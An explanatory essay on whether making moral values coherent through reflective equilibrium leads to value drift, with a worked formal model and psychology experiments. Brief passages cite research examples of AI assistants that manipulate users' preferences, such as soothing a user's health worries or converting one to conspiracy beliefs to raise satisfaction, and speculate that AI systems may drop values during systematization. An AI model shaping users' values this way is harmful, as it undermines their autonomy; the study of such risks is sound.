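# Does making moral values consistent change them for the worse? Coherence pressure, value drift and the influence of AI

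## What does it mean to make one's values consistent, and when is the result drift?

People hold many moral views, and few have checked whether they all fit together. Someone may believe for decades that lying is wrong, that friends have a special claim to help and that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, without asking how these beliefs bear on one another. Moral philosophers look for general principles that would explain such a collection of views, and they revise or abandon the views that do not fit. Defenders of this practice say it corrects errors, while critics think people can argue themselves out of views that were worth keeping. AI researchers have also taken up this ethical dispute, partly because AI systems now influence how people form their values.

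Here, a *commitment* is any moral judgment or value that a person holds, whether it concerns one case or many. A *principle* is a general claim that someone puts forward to explain and unify many commitments.

Suppose a housing officer, Marta, ranks applicants for public flats by need and would be ashamed to move her cousin up the list. She also pays for her daughter's violin lessons, though she knows the money would do more for a child she has never met. None of this troubles her until a colleague asks which principle lies behind both. If she answers "everyone counts equally", she will find the lessons hard to defend. "Look after your own" would justify the lessons, but also moving her cousin up the list. She could try "do what your role requires", but her colleague will then ask why roles have any authority, and whether a member of a crime family should do what his role requires too. She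 could also decline to answer and keep both commitments as they are.

### Reflective equilibrium

The usual method in moral philosophy for a problem like Marta's is reflective equilibrium, which began in logic. According to *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022), Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people can justify rules of inference only by the inferences they are willing to draw, and those inferences only by the rules. They amend a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circularity virtuous. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

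Rawls starts from "considered judgments", the ones a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. The person then looks for principles that account for these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either. Even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust is only a "provisional fixed point". Once the principles and judgments agree, the person is in reflective equilibrium, which is "reflective" because the person knows which principles the judgments conform to.

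The result depends a good deal on which judgments are included at the start. Rawls leaves out those that people make when upset or frightened. Marta's devotion to her daughter is lasting, so it presumably qualifies, but it is not easy to distinguish a feeling that distorts a judgment from one that grounds it. Rawls also leaves out judgments that people have little confidence in. Knight objects to this in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, using an example in which principles P and Q each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone leans weakly towards all ten of P's verdicts and is completely sure of just one of Q's. If only confident judgments count, that one case is enough to favour Q. Knight thinks it bizarre to give the ten weaker judgments no weight, and would include them.

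The method has a narrow and a wide version. In narrow equilibrium, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments and corrects only minor irregularities. In wide equilibrium, the person ideally considers every principle those judgments might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from psychology, economics or the philosophy of personal identity. Rawls doubted that anyone could do all of this. For Marta, the narrow version might end with a tidier statement about roles. In the wide version, she would also read utilitarians who think the violin lessons indefensible and evolutionary accounts of why parents favour their own children, and decide whether any of it should change her judgments.

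Michael DePaul distinguished a conservative reading of reflective equilibrium from a radical one. On the conservative reading, people revise their initial judgments only to remove incoherence among them, and the strength of each initial commitment determines which ones they give up. Knight reports DePaul's remark that "perhaps a machine" could then do the rest. On the radical reading, people revise wherever reflection leads, even to a conversion to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche, and experiences such as watching a film may properly influence them. Knight defends the radical reading because nobody should assume that they began with as much moral truth as they will ever have. It also seems closer to Rawls, who allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. So the method itself does not limit how far someone's values may move from where they started.

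Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe a case in which the distance looks small. Their character Oona believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, that the state should not interfere with people's harmless economic choices, and that no one should suffer poverty when there is enough for all. She could build a neat system on a roughly utilitarian principle if she dropped her commitments about desert and non-interference. She prefers a broadly Rawlsian principle of fair access to advantage, under rules that most benefit the worst off, and makes what look like modest changes to her other beliefs. She now holds that hard work "entitles" people to a reward and that taxes should pay for education and healthcare, and she makes an exception to her commitment about poverty for people who are poor through their own free choices.

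Oona is content with each step, but her original commitments gave a person who had chosen badly a claim to relief from poverty, and her revised ones do not. She could also have settled on different commitments. Rawls accepted that one person might reach different equilibria, depending on the initial judgments and the course of the reflection.

### Consistency, support and system

"Fitting together" can mean at least three things. The weakest is *consistency*, which means that no commitment or principle contradicts another. *Mutual support* is stronger, because commitments must also give reasons for one another. For example, someone might value honesty because friendship depends on it, and value friendship partly because friends are honest. The third is *systematicity*, the degree to which a small number of principles cover many cases. The colleague who asked Marta for one principle wanted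 this. *Moral systematization* is the attempt to bring one's commitments under a small set of principles.

Suppose she replies with two rules, that flats should be allocated by need alone and that people should put their families first when spending their own time and money. The rules never apply to the same act, so they cannot contradict each other. But neither gives a reason for the other, and nothing more general explains both, so her values are consistent but unsystematic. A theory can also be systematic but inconsistent. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (Sayre-McCord, 1985) gives the example of a theory whose only rule is "always keep your promises", which requires incompatible acts of anyone who has made two promises and can keep only one.

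People who want coherence often end up looking for a single principle, and Sayre-McCord's definition of coherence helps explain why. He calls a moral theory coherent if its principles are consistent, if a path of justification connects each of them to all the others, and if the theory answers every moral question that it recognises as legitimate. A theory with two basic principles that can conflict needs a priority rule to stay consistent. If there is no reason for the ranking, the rule is unconnected to the rest of the theory, which is therefore not coherent. If there is a reason for the ranking, the rule that contains it becomes the real first principle and the other two follow from it. Marta's rules avoid this argument because their conditions exclude each other. Sayre-McCord would say that this makes them plural only in an uninteresting sense, since she could join them with an "and" and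 call the result one principle. That is true, but it mainly shows that the number of principles is a crude measure of how systematic a theory is, because joining the rules with "and" doesn't provide the explanation that the colleague wanted.

There is a serious case for demanding full coherence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people have a responsibility to fit the judgments they act on into a coherent programme. Without such a demand, people can present prejudice and self-interest as principle. For example, an official who houses a cousin first can always claim that cousins are a separate matter. Sayre-McCord replies that nobody yet has the ideal theory, and that people who force their present commitments into a complete system will act on a theory that is sure to be wrong. Full coherence should at most be an ideal. The theories people actually use should be consistent and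 supported by plausible reasons.

The official could be consistent simply by writing the exception for cousins into the rule, but having to defend that exception with a plausible reason stops the official from doing so. Marta can give one plausible reason for fairness in public office and another for devotion at home, and she need not show that they are ultimately the same reason.

Accounts differ on whether reflective equilibrium requires more than this. Kauppinen and Hirvelä include simplicity among the virtues of the finished system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the index to Rawls's later *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium only as judgments at all levels of generality being in line on due reflection. Someone with many small commitments and no overarching principle could satisfy that definition.

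*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) defines its subject as the process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo, an AI researcher, is mainly interested in future AI systems but begins with examples from science and from people. Newtonian mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. Similarly, utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as anyone else and come to care primarily about maximising welfare, a value that covers many of their others. In milder cases, concern for one's own circle widens to include strangers, or scattered worries about damage to nature turn into environmentalism. The urge to systematize seems strongest in morality, and hardly anyone feels it about their taste in food.

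Marta could systematize in this sense. She might reason that children do best when their parents put them first, so favouring her daughter is one way of promoting everybody's good. She keeps the violin lessons and has her single principle, but her reason for the lessons now depends on a claim about what does the most good. If she learned that the money would do more good elsewhere, her old commitment to her daughter would still support the lessons, but the new version would not.

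On Ngo's account, people who systematize their values weigh simplicity against "conservatism", meaning the preservation of the values and goals they already have. Beliefs involve a similar trade-off, between simplicity and fit with the data. The parallel is imperfect because observations of a planet stay on record when the theory changes, whereas a person who simplifies their values alters the same values that were supposed to limit the simplification. Ngo also conjectures that the process could reinforce itself in an AI system. Once a single broad value covers all but one of the system's values, the remaining one looks disproportionately complex, and discarding it makes the whole much simpler. If people work in a similar way, the commitments most at risk would be those that don't fit with the rest, however much they mattered.

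### Three standards for calling a change drift

Some changes in values are clearly improvements. If Marta discovers that her ranking penalises applicants who cannot fill in the form in English, and corrects it, both her old values and her new ones give her reason to welcome the change. *Value drift* is a change in values that the person, by a stated standard, has no good reason to welcome. The standard has to be stated because there are at least three candidates, and a change can count as drift by one but not by another.

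Suppose that after some years of argument Marta concludes that everyone counts equally, at home as well as at work, so she stops the lessons and sends the money abroad. She has wronged her daughter by her original values, but overcome a bias by her new ones. A third way to assess the change is to ask whether she had endorsed in advance the kind of process that led to it. The change passes this test if she had resolved to follow the best arguments she could find, with time to think and freedom to stop, and then did so. It fails if zealous friends wore her down over several sleepless weekends, even though she ends up with the same views.

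Judging a change by the starting values lets us object to manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health is an easier way to do that than changing what she eats. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start. But the same standard would also keep people as they are. The paper describes a therapy chatbot that goes on encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when training began, even if he was bound to question them later.

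Growth raises another difficulty for this standard. Callard (2018) describes a puzzle in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If a person's new values are continuous with their old ones, they are only working out what they already were, but if the new values are discontinuous, the change is not their own doing. Callard's solution is that the change can depend on the values the person is trying to acquire. Someone learning to care about something new would then answer partly to a standard they do not yet fully grasp.

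Letting the later self decide instead has a problem, because whoever changes a person's values also changes the standard by which that person will judge the change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a version of this test in its proposal for governing AI's influence on people. Under its condition of "reflective endorsement", a course of events is acceptable only if the person, looking back with the preferences they hold at the end, is not too dissatisfied with it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them all the time if he became a believer. If only his final view counts, converting him is the best thing an AI system can do.

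The earlier self is not always more trustworthy than the later one. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who prefers a life of close friendships and volunteering to life as a parent, and who knows that adopting a child would reverse the preference. Neither outlook results from manipulation. Pettigrew notes that asking which preferences the person would prefer to have does not settle the matter, because those higher-order preferences often change along with the others.

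A process that people endorse in advance avoids some of this, since it allows surprising conclusions and still rules out brainwashing. Kanwal and Tran, who do not rely on the later self alone, propose conditions that such a process could include. They compare a person's expected preferences under an AI system's influence with those under a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. The gap must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay below another. The influence must also leave the person no worse informed about relevant facts. Yet people endorse a process without knowing where it leads, and may later change their minds about the rules they set. Pettigrew, discussing plans that bind a person's later choices, asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip.

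Requiring every standard to agree does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences an AI system should serve when preferences change. The strictest allows an action only if every version of the person that could come about would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In several of their examples, this rules out everything except doing nothing. The other seven also have flaws, since some allow objectionable influence and others are also too cautious to be practical. Kanwal and Tran accept that nobody can say which changes are improvements without taking a moral position.

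When someone's values change because they sought reflective equilibrium, their later self is an especially poor judge of the change. Equilibrium is by definition a state in which a person's judgments and principles agree, so anyone who reaches it will approve of the principles they have reached. The one remaining check is whether they have really reached it. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1983 that no real equilibrium exists while official theory conflicts with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". By that test, Marta has not reached equilibrium if she still lies awake over the violin lessons. But she would learn very little from sleeping soundly, and any case for calling the change drift would have to rest on the commitments she started with or the way she was led to give them up.

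## How does reflective equilibrium decide which commitments go?

People who reach reflective equilibrium approve of the principles they end up with, so their approval is poor evidence that they had to give up the commitments they lost. Goodman's original instructions do not specify which commitments should go, since they leave everything to what people are unwilling to accept or amend. Most later descriptions are about as vague. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) states the method as rules a computer can follow. This required deciding how heavily to penalize a lost commitment and how much to value a simpler theory, which informal accounts rarely do.

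### The rules

The model starts from a pool of sentences about one subject that includes the negation of each one. A fixed list of arguments gives the implications between sentences. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. The person can have no view on some sentences, and their commitments can conflict through their implications, but they never accept both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a fully consistent set of principles from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from them.

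Three measures then score a combination of commitments and theory. Each turns a penalty x into a score of 1 − x², so a perfect score is 1 and each further fault lowers the score by more than the one before.

*Account* is the match between the commitments and the theory's content. Each commitment that the theory does not imply adds 1 to the penalty, whether or not the theory contradicts it. Each sentence that the theory implies but the person has not accepted adds only 0.3. Dividing the total by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, gives x.

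*Faithfulness* compares the person's current commitments with the ones they started with. Each starting commitment they have dropped or reversed adds 1, new commitments add nothing, and the divisor is the same.

*Systematicity* depends on the theory alone. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content, so a theory scores well if it has few principles and many consequences.

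The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. In their worked examples, Beisbart and colleagues set αA at 0.35, αS at 0.55 and αF at 0.10.

The procedure alternates between two steps. First the person holds their commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. Faithfulness has no influence here, because it does not depend on the theory. Then they hold the theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest Z, and systematicity has no influence. If several options tie, the person keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. They stop when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that Z never falls along the way. The final position is therefore at least as good as the first, but only as measured by Z,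 which each step is designed to maximise.

When the process stops, it has reached equilibrium only if no other combination of commitments and theory has a higher Z and the commitments and theory are consistent with each other. *Full* equilibrium also requires the theory to imply every commitment and nothing that the person does not accept.

### Five commitments go in

The paper's examples use seven sentences, s1 to s7, which have no content. The moral reading below is not in the paper. It gives Marta, the housing officer, some commitments that she could lose.

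| Sentence | Moral reading | If s1 is true | If s2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Put your own people first in every choice, and let numbers decide between strangers | – | false |
| s2 | Maximise welfare, counting everyone equally | false | – |
| s3 | Stay loyal to a dead friend's memory | true | open |
| s4 | A parent may save their own child before two strangers | true | false |
| s5 | Among strangers, save the larger number | true | true |
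| s6 | An official must favour nobody | false | true |
| s7 | Help the victims of a distant famine | open | true |

The implications come from the paper, and the reading fits them only roughly. For example, a real utilitarian would have views about loyalty to the dead, but s2 implies nothing about it either way.

Marta begins with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7 and has no view on the two general principles. Her five commitments are consistent and none implies another, so logic does not require her to give any of them up. Beisbart and colleagues call this case C.

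| Step | What Marta does | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts s2 and s3 as her theory | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Accepts s2, rejects s1 and reverses s4 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Removes s3 from her theory | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Drops s3 as a commitment | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 |

In step 1, the theory contradicts her commitment about the parent, which adds 1 to the penalty. It also implies s2 and the negation of s1, neither of which she has accepted, and each adds 0.3. The penalty is therefore 1.6 out of 7, and account is 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948. If she had adopted her five commitments as the theory instead, account would have risen to 0.993. But five principles with only seven consequences have a systematicity of 0.673, so Z would have been 0.818.

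In step 2, her theory conflicts with her commitment about the parent. Keeping the commitment would lower her score for account by 1/49, while reversing it lowers her score for faithfulness by the same amount. Account has three and a half times the weight of faithfulness, so she reverses the commitment and now believes that a parent may not save their own child before two strangers.

Although her theory and commitments now match perfectly, she removes loyalty from the theory in step 3, because having a second principle lowers her score by 0.0112 (0.55/49), while leaving loyalty unexplained would lower it by only 0.0071 (0.35/49). Loyalty is then a commitment that nothing in her theory supports. In step 4 she drops it, because keeping it would lower her score by 0.0071 for account, while dropping it lowers her score by 0.0061 for faithfulness, which leaves her about 0.001 higher. Her theory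 and commitments stay the same in the next two steps.

Marta has never come across a reason against loyalty, and she could have kept it without contradicting her new principle. She loses it because s1, the one general principle that would have explained it, is no longer available to her. Beisbart and colleagues say that starting commitments with few connections to the rest are typically dropped. They count this in the model's favour because it helps make the final state look better justified. Ngo conjectured that an AI system might discard a leftover value for much the same reason.

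This path depends on how a tie in step 1 is broken. A theory made up of s1 and s7 also scores 0.9705, and the model chooses between the two theories at random. If it chooses the other one, Marta first reverses s6, then removes the famine from her theory, then stops believing that she should help its victims. She ends with "put your own people first in every choice" as her only principle, and with the view that officials need not be impartial. Her principle now requires her to move her cousin up the housing list, which she would have been ashamed to do before. This end state also scores 0.9918, and both end states are full equilibria.

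So the procedure does not favour impartial principles as such. In another of the paper's cases, the person starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5, which conflict because s2 rules out s4. On the reading above, this person believes in maximising welfare but also in loyalty and in the parent's priority. The procedure keeps the three narrower commitments and reverses the general principle, since s1 covers all three and nothing else in the set supports s2. Here it removes a real contradiction, which defenders of the method say is its purpose. In a further case, the person starts with Marta's commitments except that they reject s6, and the only commitment they lose is helping the famine victims. Each outcome depends on how many of the other commitments a single principle can cover.

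Four small cases could be unrepresentative, so Beisbart and colleagues ran two larger checks. In the first, they tried 500 random sets of starting commitments with the same seven sentences and the same weights. The procedure stopped at a state with the highest available Z in 95% of runs, and 75% of those states were full equilibria. In the second, they returned to their four cases and varied the weights at random 500 times, and the corresponding figures were 88% and 65%. Multiplying the percentages shows that roughly 71% of the first set of runs and 57% of the second ended in full equilibrium. Both checks measure how reliably the procedure reaches its target, not how many starting commitments survive.

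### Can a heavier weight on faithfulness protect them?

When αF, the weight on faithfulness, is 0.10, abandoning commitments lowers Marta's score only slightly. Losing two of her five commitments lowers it by 0.0082, less than the 0.0112 she would lose by adding one principle. The obvious safeguard is to raise αF.

Suppose she does this and takes the extra weight proportionally from account and systematicity. At the original weights, her starting commitments with their best theory score 0.9705, and the final state scores 0.9918. Her starting point scores higher than that final state once αF passes about 0.287, nearly three times its original value. Even then, she might not stay there, because the procedure can take her to other states.

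Marta's commitment to loyalty is easier to save than her commitment about the parent. Once αF is above about 0.115, step 4 is no longer an improvement, and she keeps her loyalty as a conviction that no principle explains. The result still counts as an equilibrium, though not as a full one. Her commitment about the parent survives only when αF passes 0.28, where faithfulness begins to outweigh account. But adding new commitments does not reduce faithfulness, so in step 2 she still accepts "maximise welfare, counting everyone equally", which implies that the parent may not put their own child first. She has kept all five of her commitments, but one of them now contradicts a principle she accepts, and raising αF further does not remove the contradiction.

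Freivogel's dissertation on the model, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), reports a similar result. Freivogel swapped the weights on account and faithfulness in the same case, giving faithfulness 0.35 and account 0.10. One of the highest-scoring states then keeps all five starting commitments and adds s1, which contradicts the commitment that officials must favour nobody. It scores 0.9918, the same as the tidy equilibrium under the original weights. Freivogel considers this state worse than the consistent commitments at the start, and concludes that Z is not in general a usable measure of coherence or justification, especially when the weights differ.

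The pattern holds beyond this example. Freivogel ran 276,000 setups with ten randomly generated sets of arguments, and looked at the runs that stopped at the highest available Z. When account had more weight than faithfulness, an average of 74% of these runs ended in full equilibrium, compared with 13% when it did not. When account had more than three times the weight, the figure was 93%. Marta also drops her loyalty in step 4 when the ratio is above three to one. This is not surprising, because full equilibrium excludes any commitment that the theory does not imply, so weights that reliably produce it will tend to remove such commitments.

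Setting αF to zero is no better. Any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score for systematicity, however little follows from it, which Freivogel treats as a defect in the measure. So without faithfulness, the best states are all the single principles in the pool that are free of contradiction, each paired with its own implications. Marta could believe that one should help the victims of a distant famine, believe nothing else, and be in full equilibrium. The stepwise procedure would still begin with a theory that suits her starting commitments, but the standard for judging the result would not depend on them. Freivogel quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's warning that, without some conservatism, a person would reduce their beliefs to the single thought that "all is one".

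Some weights allow Marta to keep all five commitments without contradiction, mainly by giving less weight to systematicity. If account has a weight of 0.80 and the other two have 0.10 each, she adopts her five commitments as five principles in step 1 and keeps them. Faithfulness has the same weight here as it did when she lost two commitments. This is still not an equilibrium by the paper's definition, because other states score higher but the procedure doesn't reach them. For the five commitments to be the best state, account and faithfulness must each have more than fifteen times the weight of systematicity, which leaves systematicity with about 0.03 at most. In this example, then, caring about staying faithful to the initial commitments isn't enough to be sure of keeping a varied set of them, and a person must also care very little about having few principles.

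### The complaint that the method changes too little

Much of the criticism of reflective equilibrium is that it changes people's existing judgments too little. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that Rawls, who had compared moral theory to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar, gave those judgments too much authority. As Beisbart and Brun explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Singer objected that this comparison lets people correct a judgment only if it was a slip, like a speaker's grammatical mistake, and not because the whole outlook behind it is wrong. Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the procedure seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a view, and Freivogel lists them among the critics who suspect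 the method is too conservative.

If reflective equilibrium requires changes only where commitments clash, it can leave mistaken commitments in place when they agree with each other. For example, a gambler might bet on 23 because it has not come up for a long time, and believe in general that a number becomes more likely the longer it goes without coming up. The bets fit the principle, but both are mistaken. Similarly, a person whose moral commitments are all shaped by the same prejudice could be consistent, and the method would then not require them to change anything.

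Beisbart and Brun answer that any commitment can be revised, and that a person must also fit their views to background theories, so the gambler who learns some probability theory can no longer keep the principle. They add that people have to aim for a systematic theory, since otherwise anyone with consistent commitments could call them all principles and stop there. People need only respect their starting commitments enough to avoid changing the subject. For example, someone who denied that promises have any force could hardly claim to have a theory of promises.

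This is a convincing answer to the charge of conservatism, but it does little to protect any particular commitment. Marta now thinks that the parent must let their own child wait, and she has no view about her friend. She still hasn't changed the subject, because her final views are about whom she should help and whom she may favour.

Freivogel also tested the objection with simulations. A poster, *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, describes 11,250 setups, which combined 225 sets of arguments with 25 sets of starting commitments and two choices of weights. Freivogel compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One, called streamlining, looks for the smallest group of starting commitments that implies the rest and uses that group as the principles. The other changes commitments only if they conflict, and then drops one at random. Freivogel compared how far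 the final commitments were from the starting ones, how often contradictions survived, and how simple the theory was.

With suitable weights, the model did significantly better than the conservative procedures, and Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative. The weights that did well were generally high for account and systematicity. With other weights, the model did worse than the baselines on distance and contradictions.

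Nearly everyone would agree about which result is better on contradictions and simplicity. On distance, the test counts moving people further from where they began as better, because its purpose was to detect a failure to move. Streamlining would have left all of Marta's commitments in place, as five separate principles. The model's standard weights give that outcome a Z of 0.820, well below every state in her step-by-step table. So the weights that best answer Singer and Brandt belong to the same family as those that made Marta lose her loyalty and her view about the parent. Someone who fears that the method preserves prejudice will want a low αF, while someone who fears that it destroys attachments will want a higher one. Which of them is right depends on whether the starting commitments were worth keeping, which the model does not assess.

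Beisbart and colleagues accept that the charge of conservatism is true for some weights and false for others. They mention three ways of setting the weights. The idea of reflective equilibrium might itself require a particular set, which researchers could seek by finding the weights whose results best match what its proponents expect. The right weights might instead vary with the topic, or each person might choose their own. They do not decide between these options, but they note that under the last one the method would give little specific guidance. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, later ran the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. They found that the results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the size of the pool that they could draw no general conclusion about how well any variant performs.

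### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is how strongly a person holds each commitment. Marta may feel that betraying her friend's memory would be unbearable and have only a mild opinion about officials, but each commitment counts as one sentence out of seven. DePaul's conservative reading of reflective equilibrium relied on this information. Beisbart and colleagues say they left it out to limit the number of adjustable quantities, and that it would be easy to add.

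Weighting commitments by strength would change the outcome. If loyalty to the friend counted double in every penalty, Marta would lose 0.0286 in account and gain only 0.0112 in systematicity by removing it from the theory in step 3. She would therefore stop after step 2, with two principles and her loyalty intact. If she instead felt twice as strongly about the parent, the tie in step 1 would disappear, she would take the path towards "put your own people first", and she would lose her impartiality at work. In both cases her strong commitment survives and a weaker one still goes, and the same weighting would protect people's deepest prejudices as well as it protects their deepest attachments.

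The model also requires far more calculation than anyone could manage. With only seven sentences, a person would have to compare 1,163 possible theories at each theory step and 2,186 possible sets of commitments at each commitment step. Beisbart and colleagues suggest a more modest version in which people change at most one commitment at a time. How real people revise their views is a separate question for psychology.

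The model also cannot represent new experiences. The pool of sentences and the implications between them stay the same throughout, so the model leaves out the film or friendship that leads someone to see a question differently. It can include background theories only if they are built into the implications at the start. Strictly speaking, it represents narrow equilibrium, and little can be concluded from it about the wide version that most defenders prefer.

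The outcome also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose Marta's pool also contained "maximise welfare, counting everyone equally, and stay loyal to a dead friend's memory", which joins two principles with Sayre-McCord's "and". As a single principle, it would get a perfect score for systematicity, and it would explain her loyalty along with everything that s2 explains. She would adopt it in step 1, reverse her view about the parent in step 2, and stop. She would keep her loyalty at the original weights, with αF still at 0.10. Beisbart and colleagues recommend keeping complicated principles out of the pool, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure simplicity. But whoever draws up the pool must then judge which principles are too complicated, and in Marta's case that judgment determines whether she keeps her loyalty before she even begins.

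## What do people give up when their principles and judgments clash?

In the computer model, Marta's commitments stay fixed until a particular step changes them, so we can always list what she has lost. Real people's views are less steady. While people are still deciding, their views of the separate considerations tend to shift to fit whichever answer is emerging. Psychologists call the measured change a *coherence shift*.

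### How a verdict changes the reasons for it

*Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) reviews experiments in which college students played judges in an invented libel case. Quest, a software company, was suing Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder, over a negative message about the company on an internet bulletin board. After he posted it, Quest's share price plummeted and the company went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether he broke a company bylaw, whether society gains from regulating speech online, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

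Before hearing about the case, the students rated similar claims in unrelated settings, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. In the first experiment, 26 students found for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the arguments did not settle the matter. Even so, 75% of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and only 5% at 1 or 2.

The two camps started with similar ratings, but by the end each had shifted towards its own verdict on all six points. Students who found for Quest had become more likely to think both that the internet resembles a newspaper and that Smith was spiteful, though neither claim is evidence for the other. Of the 21 possible pairs among the six points and the verdict, only two showed a significant positive correlation using the early ratings, compared with 20 using the final ones.

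Holyoak and Simon found that most of the shift happened before students decided the case. They told some of the students to wait for another judge's ruling, which never came, and had them rate the points in the meantime. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, had thought that people weigh their options impartially and distort them only after deciding. In later experiments the shift also appeared among students who were only trying to memorise the case or who expected to explain it to somebody else, so trying to make sense of a conflict seems to be enough to cause it.

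Simon and Holyoak explain these results by *constraint satisfaction*. On this account, a person's beliefs about the case form a network in which compatible beliefs strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other. The influence runs in both directions, so thinking Smith spiteful makes a verdict against him more attractive, and leaning towards that verdict makes his spite more believable. The beliefs keep adjusting until the network settles, with one set strong and the rival set suppressed. This would explain how students became so confident about such an evenly balanced case.

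The effect can also carry over from one case to another. In another experiment, some students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism, and others that he had a history of libelling companies. Most decided the case accordingly. All the students then judged a dispute about bonuses at a different firm, which again raised the question of whether an internet business is like a newspaper or a telephone company. What they had read about Smith slightly but detectably influenced whether they thought the second firm's employees deserved the credit for its profits. The researchers traced that influence through six successive steps.

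If moral reflection works like this, it is harder to check than it is in the model. Measuring faithfulness in the model requires a list of the original commitments, and nobody has such a list for Marta. By the time she weighs the violin lessons against "everyone counts equally", her sense of how much the lessons matter may already have changed, and she would mistake the adjusted judgment for her original one.

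But the students had probably never wondered whether the internet resembles a telephone system, and people can easily change an opinion they formed a few minutes ago. They also had nothing at stake. The experiments show how people reach a view on an unfamiliar question, but they are weak evidence about convictions that people have held for decades.

Simon and Holyoak note that in more complex situations, pressure towards coherence may produce separate clusters of belief, each internally coherent, rather than a single system. Marta's rule about need at work and her rule about family at home could be two such clusters, and they might have stayed separate if her colleague had not asked what lay behind both. Simon and Holyoak also describe William McGuire's 1960 finding that merely asking people for their beliefs on a complex issue brought out the inconsistencies, and that the beliefs then became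 more consistent.

Holyoak and Powell (2019), in *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction*, extend the account to ethics. They agree with the philosopher Joshua May that emotion is not the main driver of moral judgment, but they argue that it interacts with beliefs, values and principles in the same, partly unconscious search for coherence. This is a theoretical proposal in a short commentary. If it is right, feelings are not inherently more or less likely to give way than principles. Marta's love for her daughter could lead her to revise a principle that conflicts with it, or a principle with enough support elsewhere could weaken her confidence that the love justifies what she does. Experiments in which people have to choose can test which happens more often.

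### Most people drop the principle

In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) asked 543 people recruited online which of several general principles about populations they endorsed. The principles included two versions of utilitarianism and a Pareto principle, which holds roughly that a change is an improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. The participants also judged specific cases that could conflict with the principles. When someone's answers clashed, they could give up the principle, change their judgment about the case or leave the conflict unresolved.

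In Schoenegger and Grodeck's study, participants were significantly more likely to revoke the principle than to change their judgment about the case, though some wanted to keep the principle. Fewer people endorsed utilitarianism if they had already seen the cases, but the order of the questions had no significant effect on support for the Pareto principle or for the "person-affecting" principle, which ties the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people.

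Participants were not deeply attached to principles they had agreed to on a website a few minutes earlier, but they had only just made their judgments about the cases too, and they kept those more often. A more serious limitation is that each conflict involved one principle and one case, in isolation from the participant's other commitments. In Marta's first run through the model, the principle that overrode her judgment about the parent also explained several other commitments, which would have been left unexplained if she had given it up. The participants had much less to lose by revoking a principle.

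A single case can have some lasting effect on how strongly people hold a principle. In a 2015 experiment, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel took people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving lives and gave them a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to do what saves the most lives. The participants kept their judgment about the case but endorsed the principle less strongly afterwards, and this was still so several hours later. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment as evidence that deliberation can change minds.

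People also seem wary of general rules as such. Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked whether it is right to rescue one person ahead of another because the first will be more useful to society. Participants were more willing to support a single such choice than a general rule, even when the rule covered only identical cases. So someone can approve of an act but be reluctant to endorse the principle it implies. The gap shrank when people considered the single choice and the rule side by side, as philosophers' questions usually make them do.

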